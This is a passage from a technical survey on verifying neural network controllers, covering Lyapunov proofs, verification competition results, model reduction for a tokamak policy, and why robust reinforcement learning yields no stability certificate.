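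Most methods leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the proof. The proof then shows only that the state reaches this neighbourhood, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that this does not establish asymptotic stability. This weaker guarantee would be enough for many machines, as long as the state cannot leave the neighbourhood again and the neighbourhood is smaller than the acceptable error.

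A separate argument can cover the excluded ball around the target. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, add a quadratic term to V and choose it so that V must decrease near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* linearises the closed loop and finds a second, quadratic Lyapunov function. This function decreases at states within a certain distance of the target, and that distance depends on how strongly the dynamics curve. The excluded ball has to fit well inside it. In one example, a magnetically levitated ball, the excluded radius was 0.04 in scaled units and the largest permissible radius was 0.062. But the method estimates the curvature from sampled states, so this last step is not proved for the states in between, which is the problem the verifier is supposed to solve. A proved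 bound on the curvature would complete the argument.

### From two states to eight

In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao used the learner–verifier loop to train a controller and a Lyapunov network together, with a satisfiability solver as the verifier. Yang and colleagues report that the method struggled with systems of more than two states. The 2019 pendulum example also allowed a torque more than eight times the largest torque from gravity, so the actuator's limit hardly mattered. In 2023, Wu and colleagues handled a four-state system, a pole balanced on a cart, and also reported a result for a six-state aircraft. Yang and colleagues later found that the verification code for the aircraft had missed parts of the region, and training failed once they corrected the code.

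Yang and colleagues made the problem easier by changing the condition. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a chosen box, then took the largest level set of V that fitted inside. For the sampled plant, no controller could meet this condition on a box from −3 to 3, because states beyond 2 always escape. The new condition requires that, at each state in the box, either V is at least some threshold ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. The certified region consists of the states in the box where V is below ρ. With V = x² and ρ = 3.61, this region is |x| < 1.9, and V need not fall at states farther out.

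The region can also extend right up to the sides of the box. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the new condition certifies a whole square, while the old one certifies only the largest disc inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the square's area.

Yang and colleagues used only the fast gradient search during training and ran α,β-CROWN afterward. They certified neural controllers that measure the full state and, for the first time, ones that have to estimate it. One of the estimating controllers keeps a simulated quadrotor, which moves in a vertical plane, at a constant height using six lidar distance readings. A second network estimates the state. The proof has to cover eight dimensions, four for the physical state and four for the estimation errors, and it took 8.9 hours.

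*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced this time by training on the verifier's bounds instead of on individual states. Each training example in the method, CT-BaB, is a small box of states, and the loss measures how far the verifier's bound for that box is from proving the decrease. After each pass through the data, the method splits the boxes that still fail. For the lidar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million, and 94 per cent of them passed by the end of training. The verifier finished in 0.8 hours when it started from these boxes, but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole region.

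| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues: time | CT-BaB: time | CT-BaB: growth in certified volume | CT-BaB: share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1× | 88% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0× | 52% |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16× | 1% |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164× | 0.1% |

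The times cover verification only, and training the lidar controller with CT-BaB took another 2 hours. The last column is calculated from the published volumes. In eight dimensions, a 164-fold increase in volume corresponds to a region only 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Even the enlarged region fills about a thousandth of the box, partly for a geometric reason. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the true region of attraction also takes up a share of a box that shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, has handled only low-dimensional systems.

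All these methods start from known equations, whereas *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* requires only a list of the functions that can appear in the equations, and estimates their coefficients from measurements. For the levitated ball, which has three states, 50 measurements were enough. The controller and V each had one hidden layer of 80 neurons, and a tanh at the controller's output kept the voltage within its limits. dReal then verified a box that extends 1.5 millimetres on either side of the target air gap of 7 millimetres.

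### Splitting a Lyapunov network into linear regions

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of ReLU networks. Within each of many regions separated by flat boundaries, such a network is a linear function plus a constant. For example, V = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one region on each side of zero.

The program Hyperlyve lists all the regions of a Lyapunov network V by crossing from each one into its neighbours. To confirm that V is positive, it only has to check the corners of each region, because V is linear there and takes its lowest value at a corner. V falls wherever the product of its gradient and dx/dt is negative. The gradient is constant within a region, so the only remaining nonlinearity is in the plant and its controller, which Hyperlyve bounds by linear bound propagation and branch and bound. This makes the bounds tighter near the origin, where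 Hyperlyve leaves out a neighbourhood of radius 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for two tools based on dReal.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a Lyapunov network is co-NP-complete. If V is invalid, a single state that violates the conditions proves it, and checking that state is quick. But unless P equals NP, no algorithm can confirm every valid V in polynomial time. Their proof for the decrease condition starts from the problem of deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero or more anywhere inside a polyhedron, which is known to be hard. Quadratic dynamics and a single linear region of V are therefore enough to make the check hard. This is a worst-case result, so many useful cases may still be easy.

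The paper's headline figure is that Hyperlyve lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. That ratio compares it with the slower of two competitors on one network, where Hyperlyve took 8.0 seconds and the competitors took 350 and 1,212 seconds. On three smaller networks, a competitor was faster. Hyperlyve's advantage is clearest on large networks. It listed the 6.4 million regions of one network in under 16 minutes, while both competitors timed out after an hour.

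Hyperlyve produced complete stability proofs for two systems with neural controllers. For a pendulum whose controller has two layers of 6 neurons, it trained and verified a Lyapunov function V with 37 regions in 11 seconds. For a two-jointed robot arm with four states and a controller with four layers of 64 neurons, it needed 3,010 regions and 53 minutes. None of the three other methods produced a usable certificate for the arm. Checking the finished V took Hyperlyve 143 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier reached the one-hour limit. Hyperlyve also handled epidemic models with up to ten states, but these had no controller. It cannot yet train a controller.

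Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole box as certified, which is too generous. V can fall everywhere in a box while the state leaves through one of its sides, after which the proof no longer applies. One of their test systems is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂

in a box from −10 to 10. From x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 5, x₁ increases at a rate of 40, so the state leaves the box immediately. This system happens to be stable everywhere, but the check inside the box does not prove it. Without a further argument, the guaranteed region is only the largest level set of V that fits inside, so the certified volume may not be larger than that of methods that certify a region of attraction directly.

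### What the proof covers

A Lyapunov proof of this kind applies to one set of equations in one bounded region. Most of the certificates above assume exact parameters, no disturbances and no delay beyond what the equations include. The lidar example allows for uncertainty in the initial state but assumes perfect sensor readings.

A one-sample delay destabilises the two-neuron loop, making small deviations grow by about 22 per cent per step. The same delay destabilised the MPC law on this plant. Adding the command in transit to the model as an extra state again accounts for the delay, but each sample of delay adds a dimension to the search.

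The verifier can treat an uncertain parameter in the same way. If the factor 1.5 can be anything from 1.4 to 1.6, V = x² still falls for every factor in that range, but only while |x| is below 1.67. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* handles noisy measurements similarly, adding terms to the decrease condition that bound the effect of the noise, so that V falls for every model consistent with the data. The method certified a pendulum from 50 measurements with errors of up to 0.01. Its bound on the total noise grows with the number of measurements, so extra data makes the proof harder. The paper reports success with up to 1,000 measurements. The certificate covers errors in the estimated coefficients, but still not disturbances or delays while the controller is running.

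### Adding disturbances and noise

When the plant has a bounded disturbance d, V must fall for every possible value of d, so the verifier searches over states and disturbances together. If d can change the next state of the sampled plant by up to 0.2, V = x² falls for every d only when |x| is between 0.2 and 1.6, the same limits that tube MPC gave.

When a system has random noise, a large enough shock can make V rise from any state. The condition is therefore that V falls on average, and the proof bounds a probability. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues extended the learner–verifier loop to such systems in 2023. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each next state of the sampled plant. V then falls on average while |x| is between 0.1 and 1.99. Starting from x = 1, where V is 1, the probability that |x| reaches 1.99 before falling below 0.1 is at most 1/1.99²,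 or about 25 per cent.

The true probability is practically zero, since the loop moves from 1 to about 0.5 and then to about 0. A V that rises more steeply would give a tighter bound. No choice of V could prove that the state stays in the region forever, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and will eventually push the state beyond what the actuator can correct. A guarantee for this plant can only cover a limited time or, as here, the time until the state first reaches the target.

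## How far are the controllers that can be verified from those that run on hardware?

Verified networks have modestly fewer neurons than deployed ones, but the gap in plant size is much larger. The biggest plant in the verification benchmarks below has 12 states, while the plasma model behind one tokamak policy has 386.

Two annual competitions show what verification tools can do. In VNN-COMP, tools check properties of a network by itself, such as whether its output stays within a given range for every input in a given set. Some of its benchmarks build a plant model into the network, so the result gives some information about a control loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. In the ARCH competition, the network is connected to a plant's equations, and tools determine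 which states the plant can reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. The table compares some of these benchmarks with the policy that Xing and colleagues ran on the EXL-50U tokamak.

| Controller | Plant states | Policy inputs | Hidden units | Plant model | Property proved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6 | 275 parameters in all | Small network fitted to the equations | V falls in rings around the target | Ladner and colleagues |
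| Safety certificates for common control tasks | 2–6 | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 parameters in all | Built into the network | State never leaves a safe set | Ladner and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | none | 5 | 300 | None | Limits on single pieces of advice | Ladner and colleagues |
| VerticalCAS, climb advice for aircraft | 3 | 3 | 100 in each of 9 networks | Altitude equations in 1 s steps | No near collision in 10 steps, for some starts | Sasaki and colleagues |
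| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | 512 | Linear equations | None for the full set of starts | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 12 | 192 | Nonlinear equations | Reaches a set altitude within 5 s | Sasaki and colleagues |
| EXL-50U vertical position | 386 | 1 | 1,024 | Circuit equations, updated every 10 ms | None | Xing and colleagues |

No controller in the ARCH benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons, so the EXL-50U policy is just outside their size range. Neural policies have also controlled plasmas on the TCV and DIII-D tokamaks.

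Robots fall between the benchmarks and the tokamak in number of states. A racing drone has the same 12 states as the quadrotor, plus four rotor speeds, for a total of 16. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 12 joint angles and six body coordinates, each with a velocity, for a total of 36. Delay adds more states because commands in transit also count. If the cheap four-legged robot with the 76-millisecond actuator delay receives 50 commands a second, four sets of 12 commands are in transit at any moment, which raises the total to 84.

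### What the tools solved

The ARCH tools use reachability analysis. A tool starts from a set of possible states and computes a range that contains every command the network could give for them. It then uses the plant's equations to compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach by the next command, and repeats from there. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, no trajectory does. If one does touch it, the result is usually inconclusive, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones. The proof covers only the chosen starting states and a limited period, whereas a Lyapunov proof can hold for all time.

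These are the verification times for three of the four tools in 2026, all on the same hardware. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control: avoid an unsafe set | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | inconclusive | 67 s | 825 s |
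| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | inconclusive |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 227 s, smaller set of starts | inconclusive | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | – | inconclusive |

The quadrotor result is impressive, but it covers a mild manoeuvre. The starting positions and velocities vary by up to 0.4 in each direction, and the vehicle always starts level and not rotating. A guarantee for a racing drone would also have to cover steep banks and fast turns.

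In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the tools checked four initial climb rates. If the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration, the network's advice prevents a near collision for two of those rates and fails for the other two. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, the advice works for only one. Each check took less than half a second. None of the proofs covers a pilot whose choices vary from one second to the next, which the full benchmark requires.

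A verdict can also depend on how the tool models the computer. In a pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required range within half a second. The fourth, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and it found a starting state from which the same network gets the pendulum there too late.

The planar quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP contained 80 problems. In each, a tool had to determine whether a Lyapunov function meets its conditions throughout one ring of states, with an average time limit of less than half a minute. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, solved all 80, proving that the conditions hold in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12. Two other tools found some of the counterexamples but proved nothing. Three tools solved all 12 of the competition's safety-certificate problems, and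 α,β-CROWN needed less than 3 seconds for each.

Three tools also answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first posed these questions, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Progress on networks of this size has been rapid. But the ACAS Xu questions concern single outputs of the network, so the answers don't show that two aircraft following its advice stay apart.

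### Why larger plants are so much harder

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 500,000 times as many as the planar quadrotor benchmark has. Those properties concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. A controller proof has to cover a whole region of states, and the behavior of the network and the plant can vary widely across that region.

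Verification tools handle a large region by splitting it, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of dimensions split. Halving the range of every state gives 4,096 pieces for 12 states, 69 billion for 36 and about 10¹¹⁶ for 386. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, although only six of the 12 states vary at the start. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of those six states a hundredfold, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

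Errors also accumulate from step to step. Take the sampled plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u from the earlier sections, with the two-neuron network that applies u = −1.5x, clipped at ±1. From any start between 1 and 1.2, the state is exactly zero after three steps. Suppose a tool calculates the exact range of u at each step but treats u and x as independent:

| Step | True range of x | Computed range of x |
|---|---|---|
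| 0 | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.05 to 1.05 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.58 to 2.58 |

By the fourth step, the computed range extends beyond ±2, where no controller could bring the state back. Real tools track how the command depends on the state, so their errors grow more slowly, but they still grow. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this growth makes the cart and pole hard to verify. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CORA's developers could verify it only after cutting the starting range of each state variable to 40 per cent, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. The simulated EXL-50U loop runs at 10,000 steps a second, so it takes 500 steps in 0.05 seconds.

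The docking benchmark is hard to verify even though it has few states and linear equations. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The small starting margin may be another reason. The fastest, closest start has a speed of 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403, so any computed set that overestimates the speed by more than 2 per cent fails immediately. JuliaReach did prove the property when its developers halved the starting speeds.

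A verification tool needs the plant written as equations, but engineers train many policies on simulators, which are programs. A simulator of a walking robot, for example, determines at every time step which feet touch the ground and calculates the contact forces numerically. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists producing correct and useful abstractions of a reinforcement learning policy's training environment as one of the current challenges. The EXL-50U simulator is easier to express mathematically because it uses linear equations, but it replaces their matrices every 10 milliseconds with new ones from a recorded discharge, so a proof for one recording would not cover the next discharge.

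Sensors also make verification harder because they rarely measure the whole state. The basic EXL-50U policy receives only the plasma's vertical displacement, but the currents in the coils and vessel also affect what happens next. A Lyapunov function for the full model would therefore have to include all 386 states. Controllers that use cameras are even harder to verify because a proof needs a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, replaces the camera with a second network that generates the runway view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This makes the problem small enough to solve, but the result covers only images that the second network can generate.

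### Would faster verifiers close the gap?

Verifiers are getting faster. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team reports that a new method more than halved the running time for neural Lyapunov functions. The quadrotor times of Yang and colleagues grew by a factor of about 2.8 per dimension between six and eight dimensions. At that rate, halving the running time would allow only two thirds of an extra dimension in the same time, and a 36-state robot would take trillions of times as long as the eight-dimensional case. The rate is only a rough guide because these are different systems, but no plausible error in it would make faster verifiers alone enough for 36 states. A drone with 12 to 16 states is a more realistic target.

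The ARCH results support the same conclusion. JuliaReach became two to three and a half times faster on several benchmarks between 2025 and 2026, but the tools solved essentially the same problems as before. One year is a short time, and few problems remained open, but solving those evidently requires tighter sets more than speed.

Changing the training can help much more. One ARCH benchmark has two networks of the same size that steer a simple robot around an obstacle. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second with weight updates based on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the first network in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, while JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the second. This helps engineers who can retrain their policy, but not those with a running policy that nobody wants to change.

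Fast verifiers can also give unreliable verdicts. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. In the longer term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proofs on reduced models

The EXL-50U loop may be easier to verify than its 386 states suggest. The basic policy has about 198,000 parameters, but it takes one number and outputs another, so an engineer can plot it as a single curve. The plant model can also be reduced to two states, one for the growing vertical motion and one for everything else, as Xing and colleagues did to design an LQR controller for comparison.

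A proof on the small model can cover the large one if it allows for the difference between them. Engineers can keep the unstable part of the plant exactly and reduce only the stable part, using balanced truncation, a standard method with an error bound. The method assigns each pattern of internal state a number σ, which measures how much it contributes to the response, and discards the patterns with the smallest σs. The peak error is at most twice the sum of the discarded σs. In the EXL-50U model, at one moment of one discharge, all the σs except the largest make up 5.8 per cent of the total. Keeping only the pattern with the largest σ therefore gives an error of at most about 12 per cent of the stable part's peak gain. Because this error is a stable system, the small-gain theorem can cover it. For comparison, the running example dx/dt = ax + u with k = 2a tolerates any stable error added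 to the plant's response, up to half the size of that response at zero frequency.

This calculation is not yet a proof for EXL-50U. Xing and colleagues adjusted the gain of their two-state model after the reduction, so its error must be recalculated. The bound also assumes that the discarded states start at zero, but earlier plasma motion leaves currents in the vessel. Finally, the verifier would have to check the policy's curve together with the error over a stated range of displacements.

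Verifying a policy with one input might not require a reduced model. If the ratio of command to displacement stays between two limits k₁ and k₂, the circle criterion applies. This extension of the Nyquist criterion replaces the point −1 with a disk that spans −1/k₁ to −1/k₂. The plant's frequency response must stay outside the disk and encircle it the required number of times. Calculating that response for 386 states is routine. The proof holds only while the displacement stays in the range where the limits apply.

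Researchers have tried parts of this approach. Junnarkar and colleagues did so in their rigid-rod proof, but the disk they used was too small to cover the flexible rod. The planar quadrotor benchmark replaces the vehicle's equations with a small network that approximates them, so its proofs apply only to the approximation. Extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the fitting error.

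Arjomandbigdeli and Bak simplified the controller instead of the plant. They approximated the 203,000-parameter taxiing network using linear formulas, each with a margin for error. In VNN-COMP 2026, nine tools checked 60 of these margins. All nine reported that 59 were large enough and found a counterexample to the other one. The polynomial approximations in earlier sections lacked this check, and the one failure shows why it is necessary.

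For EXL-50U, the reduction error is probably a smaller problem than the mismatch between the simulation and the real machine. To make their simulations resemble two real discharges, Xing and colleagues had to multiply the simulated position by 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other, which changes the loop gain by the same factors. Without the correction, the simulated controller tended to lose the second plasma, although the real controller had kept it under control. A proof that allowed for a 12 per cent reduction error but used the uncorrected model would not have covered either discharge.

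## What does robust reinforcement learning optimise, and why does it yield no certificate?

Since verification tools can handle only small plants, most engineers who want a robust neural policy try to train it to be robust. Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy on many versions of the plant, or against disturbances chosen to make it fail. Its objectives resemble those of robust control, and one is taken directly from that field. But training tests the policy on only some of the possible plants and disturbances, so it doesn't prove how the policy behaves on the rest.

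### Four objectives

All four objectives use the return, the sum of the rewards r(x_t, u_t) over one run, or episode, of T steps. They differ in what varies between runs and in whether the policy π must do well on average or in the worst case.

**Average return.** In domain randomisation, the simulator draws its physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction or delays, from a distribution ρ at the start of each episode. Training then maximises the average:

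max over π of E_{ξ∼ρ} [ Σ r(x_t, u_t) ]

*Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) writes this objective as an average over a family of plants. A good average doesn't require stability on every member, even though the family resembles an uncertainty set. Suppose 99 per cent of the simulators run the plant dx/dt = ax + u and 1 per cent run dx/dt = 3ax + u, with feedback u = −kx. Each run starts at x = 1, and its cost is the integral of u², or a fixed 20a if the state diverges. The gain k = 2a gives a cost of 2a on the common plant but fails to stabilise the rare one, for an average of 2.18a. Any gain that stabilises both plants has an average cost of at least 2.52a. Training therefore favours a controller that fails on one plant in a hundred, unless the penalty for divergence is more than about 27 times the cost of a run on the common plant with k = 2a.

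**Worst case over a set.** A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with a set 𝒫 of models:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E_P [ Σ r(x_t, u_t) ]

In the example, this objective selects k = 6a, which stabilises both plants at a worst cost of 6a. But neither plant has a lag, and the higher gain cuts the delay margin on the common plant from 0.605/a to 0.24/a. Algorithms can compute the worst case exactly for suitable sets if there are few enough states to list in a table, but they have to approximate it with continuous states and neural networks.

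**A trained adversary.** Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network ν to apply forces that reduce the policy's return:

max over π of min over ν of E [ Σ r(x_t, π(x_t), ν(x_t)) ]

The method trains the policy for a while with the adversary frozen, then trains the adversary with the policy frozen, and repeats. On four simulated walking and swimming tasks, its policies achieved a higher average reward than ordinarily trained ones, even with no disturbance.

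Pinto and colleagues took from H-infinity control the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. For example, if the true growth rate is a + e rather than a, the extra force is e·x. This force grows with |x|, so an adversary limited to a force W can match it only while |x| is below W/e.

Choosing W is difficult. With a growth rate of 3 and the controller's push limited to 6, an adversary's force of 2 shrinks the region from which any controller can recover from |x| < 2 to |x| < 1.33, and a force of 6 eliminates the region. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that attacks of fixed strength tend to be either too destructive or too weak, and its method adjusts the strength to the situation. Even with a reasonable limit, the adversary can learn faster than the policy and make training unstable, as *Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out.

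**Sensor errors.** Here the plant stays the same, but the policy sees x_t + δ_t instead of x_t:

max over π of min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E [ Σ r(x_t, π(x_t + δ_t)) ]

For a fixed policy, finding the worst errors is a reinforcement learning problem, so engineers can train a network to do it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this result to earlier work, which also showed that there may be no policy that is best from every state under such errors.

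### How the trained policies perform

The broadest recent comparison is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 changes to simulated tasks. It scored them on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a good one. The robust algorithms led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. For the walking robots, the mildest changes altered gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 per cent, and the most severe by 40 per cent. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, and the robust algorithms lost more points.

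Chen and colleagues also tested several changes at once on a simulated one-legged hopper: altered masses, friction and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy torques and delayed commands. The two strongest robust policies, neither of which had trained with delays, fell below half their normal scores. In the locomotion task, a delay of only 8 or 16 milliseconds by itself reduced the score by about two thirds. Domain randomisation of physical parameters was the most robust to delay, although its stated target is changes in the plant's dynamics. An algorithm's stated target therefore does not reliably predict what its policies tolerate.

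A policy can also fail in ways that its reward doesn't measure. In one test, a policy trained with domain randomisation controlled a robot arm opening a drawer under fourteen conditions, each beyond its training range. One condition delayed its commands by 67 milliseconds, twice the longest delay in training. The policy succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes but exceeded the allowance for straining the arm's joint limits in every episode. A method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes succeeded equally often and stayed within the allowance in 84 per cent of episodes.

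Robust methods also showed limits on other benchmarks. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, tested a robust algorithm on a four-legged robot under changing gravity and wind. It performed significantly worse than under constant conditions, even though it had trained with these changes. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a new robust method matched or beat its competitors under most changes to an inverted pendulum, but its performance, like that of most competitors, declined when the cart became much heavier.

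### Why a trained adversary cannot certify a policy

Let J(w) be the policy's loss under a disturbance w. Training finds some disturbance w′, while a certificate needs a number B that no allowed disturbance can exceed:

J(w′) ≤ max over w of J(w) ≤ B

The adversary gives only a lower bound on the policy's worst-case loss. If it finds a large loss, the policy is vulnerable, but a small loss could mean either that the policy is robust or that the adversary missed the worst disturbance. We can't determine which from the training record.

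The difference matters even for the running example, dx/dt = ax + u with u = −2ax. A constant sensor error shifts the state by twice the error. This is the largest possible amplification, and the loop tolerates relative plant errors up to its inverse, 50 per cent. If the adversary settles on a sinusoidal error at frequency a, it finds an amplification of 1.41, which suggests that the loop tolerates relative errors up to 71 per cent. An engineer who relied on this figure would accept plants that the controller cannot stabilise. Missing the worst disturbance always makes the tolerance look larger than it is.

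A gradient search can stall before it finds the worst disturbance, as in the search for Lyapunov counterexamples, and here it also works from noisy estimates of the return. A longer search may find a worse disturbance. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) froze a driving policy and trained an adversary against it. At first the policy had no collisions, but its performance dropped rapidly as the adversary trained. The policy never changed, so it had avoided collisions at first only because the adversary was still weak. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews a series of sensor attacks from across the field, several of which also degraded policies that researchers had considered robust.

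Domain randomisation has this problem too, since the worst plant sampled can't be worse than the worst plant in the whole range. It usually samples without searching for bad cases, so the gap between the two may be larger.

#### Bounds for finished policies

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, compute a bound on the correct side after training. They bound a policy's reward under sensor errors from below, which is the same as bounding its loss from above. To do this, they add Gaussian noise to the policy's measurements. A small sensor error then shifts a wide distribution only slightly, which limits its effect on the outcome. For example, their formula implies that an error of half the noise's standard deviation can change the probability of any outcome by at most 20 percentage points.

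This guarantee is limited. It assumes that the whole error occurs at the first step, and it holds with 99 per cent confidence because it relies on sampled runs. The experiments covered small tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. The guarantee covers only the reward over a finite episode with the plant unchanged, so it doesn't prove stability or give a margin for plant error.

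### Slow instability in short episodes

Even a perfect adversary would maximise the wrong quantity if the episodes were too short. Suppose the deviation in a closed loop grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1a. Over an episode of length 5/a, it grows by a factor of only e^0.5, or about 1.65. Over an experiment ten times as long, it grows by a factor of about 150.

The return barely registers the difference between stable and unstable loops in this range. These are the integrals of x² from a starting deviation of 1:

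| Closed loop | Episode of length 5/a | Infinite episode |
|---|---|---|
| Decays at 0.1a | 3.2/a | 5/a |
| Neither grows nor decays | 5/a | infinite |
| Grows at 0.1a | 8.6/a | infinite |

In the short episode, the cost rises smoothly across the stability limit, so a modest saving in control effort could outweigh the increase. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, which makes slow growth even harder to detect. Longer episodes help, but for any finite length, some growth is too slow to detect. With an infinite episode and no discounting, the cost separates stable loops from unstable ones, and the theory of linear plants relies on this.

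### The linear-quadratic exception

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the game against an adversary does give a guarantee. Take the one-line plant with a disturbance, dx/dt = ax + u + w, and the controller u = −kx. Instead of a hard limit on its force, the adversary pays a price of γ² per unit of w². The controller wants to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the integral of

u² − γ²w²

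over an infinite time. Suppose the worst-case cost from state x is p x². The adversary's best disturbance is then w = (p/γ²) x, and p must satisfy

p²/γ² − 2(k − a) p + k² = 0

This equation has a real solution only if γ is at least k/(k − a). For smaller γ, the adversary can drive the cost up without limit. This bound is also the peak gain of T, the function that determines how much relative plant error the loop tolerates. A finite worst-case cost therefore proves that the loop is stable for every stable relative error below 1/γ. For k = 2a, the smallest possible γ is 2, so the guarantee covers stable relative errors below the familiar 50 per cent.

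The adversary's answer can serve as a certificate here because it is the exact maximum, calculated from an equation, so the lower and upper bounds coincide. The same holds with many states, where a matrix P replaces p. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for the worst disturbance and the condition on P and γ under which the maximisation is strictly concave and so has only one maximum.

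#### Keeping the guarantee during training

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, asked whether policy-gradient methods can solve this problem without losing robustness during optimisation. They considered plants of the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Dw with u = −Kx, and required the peak gain from the disturbance w to a weighted combination of states and inputs to stay below γ.

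In ordinary LQR, the cost goes to infinity as the gains approach the stability limit, so small enough steps that lower the cost cannot cross it. The worst-case cost need not go to infinity at the robustness limit. In the one-line example with γ = 3, the constraint requires k to be above 1.5a, and the worst-case cost at that limit is only 4.5a. The gradient still points away from the limit when there is a single gain, but with many gains, a step that lowers the cost may cross it.

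Zhang and colleagues proved that two methods nevertheless stay inside. One of them, the natural policy gradient, updates the gains by

K′ = K − 2η [ (R + BᵀP̃B) K − BᵀP̃A ]

Here R is the penalty on control effort, and P̃ is the matrix P adjusted for the adversary's best response. If the step size η is at most 1/(2‖R + BᵀP̃B‖), every new controller satisfies the robustness constraint. The other method, Gauss-Newton, has a similar rule. At each step, the proof takes the matrix P that certifies the old controller, changes it slightly, and shows that the changed matrix certifies the new one. Both methods also converge to the best controller that meets the constraint. In the one-line example with γ = 3, the best such controller is k = 2.25a, which tolerates relative errors up to 56 per cent.

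The result requires an initial controller that already satisfies the robustness constraint, and the proof assumes exact gradients, which require a model. Zhang and colleagues could not show that the plain policy gradient keeps the controller within the constraint. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) studies the derivative-free version and how many samples it needs.

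#### What fails for deep networks

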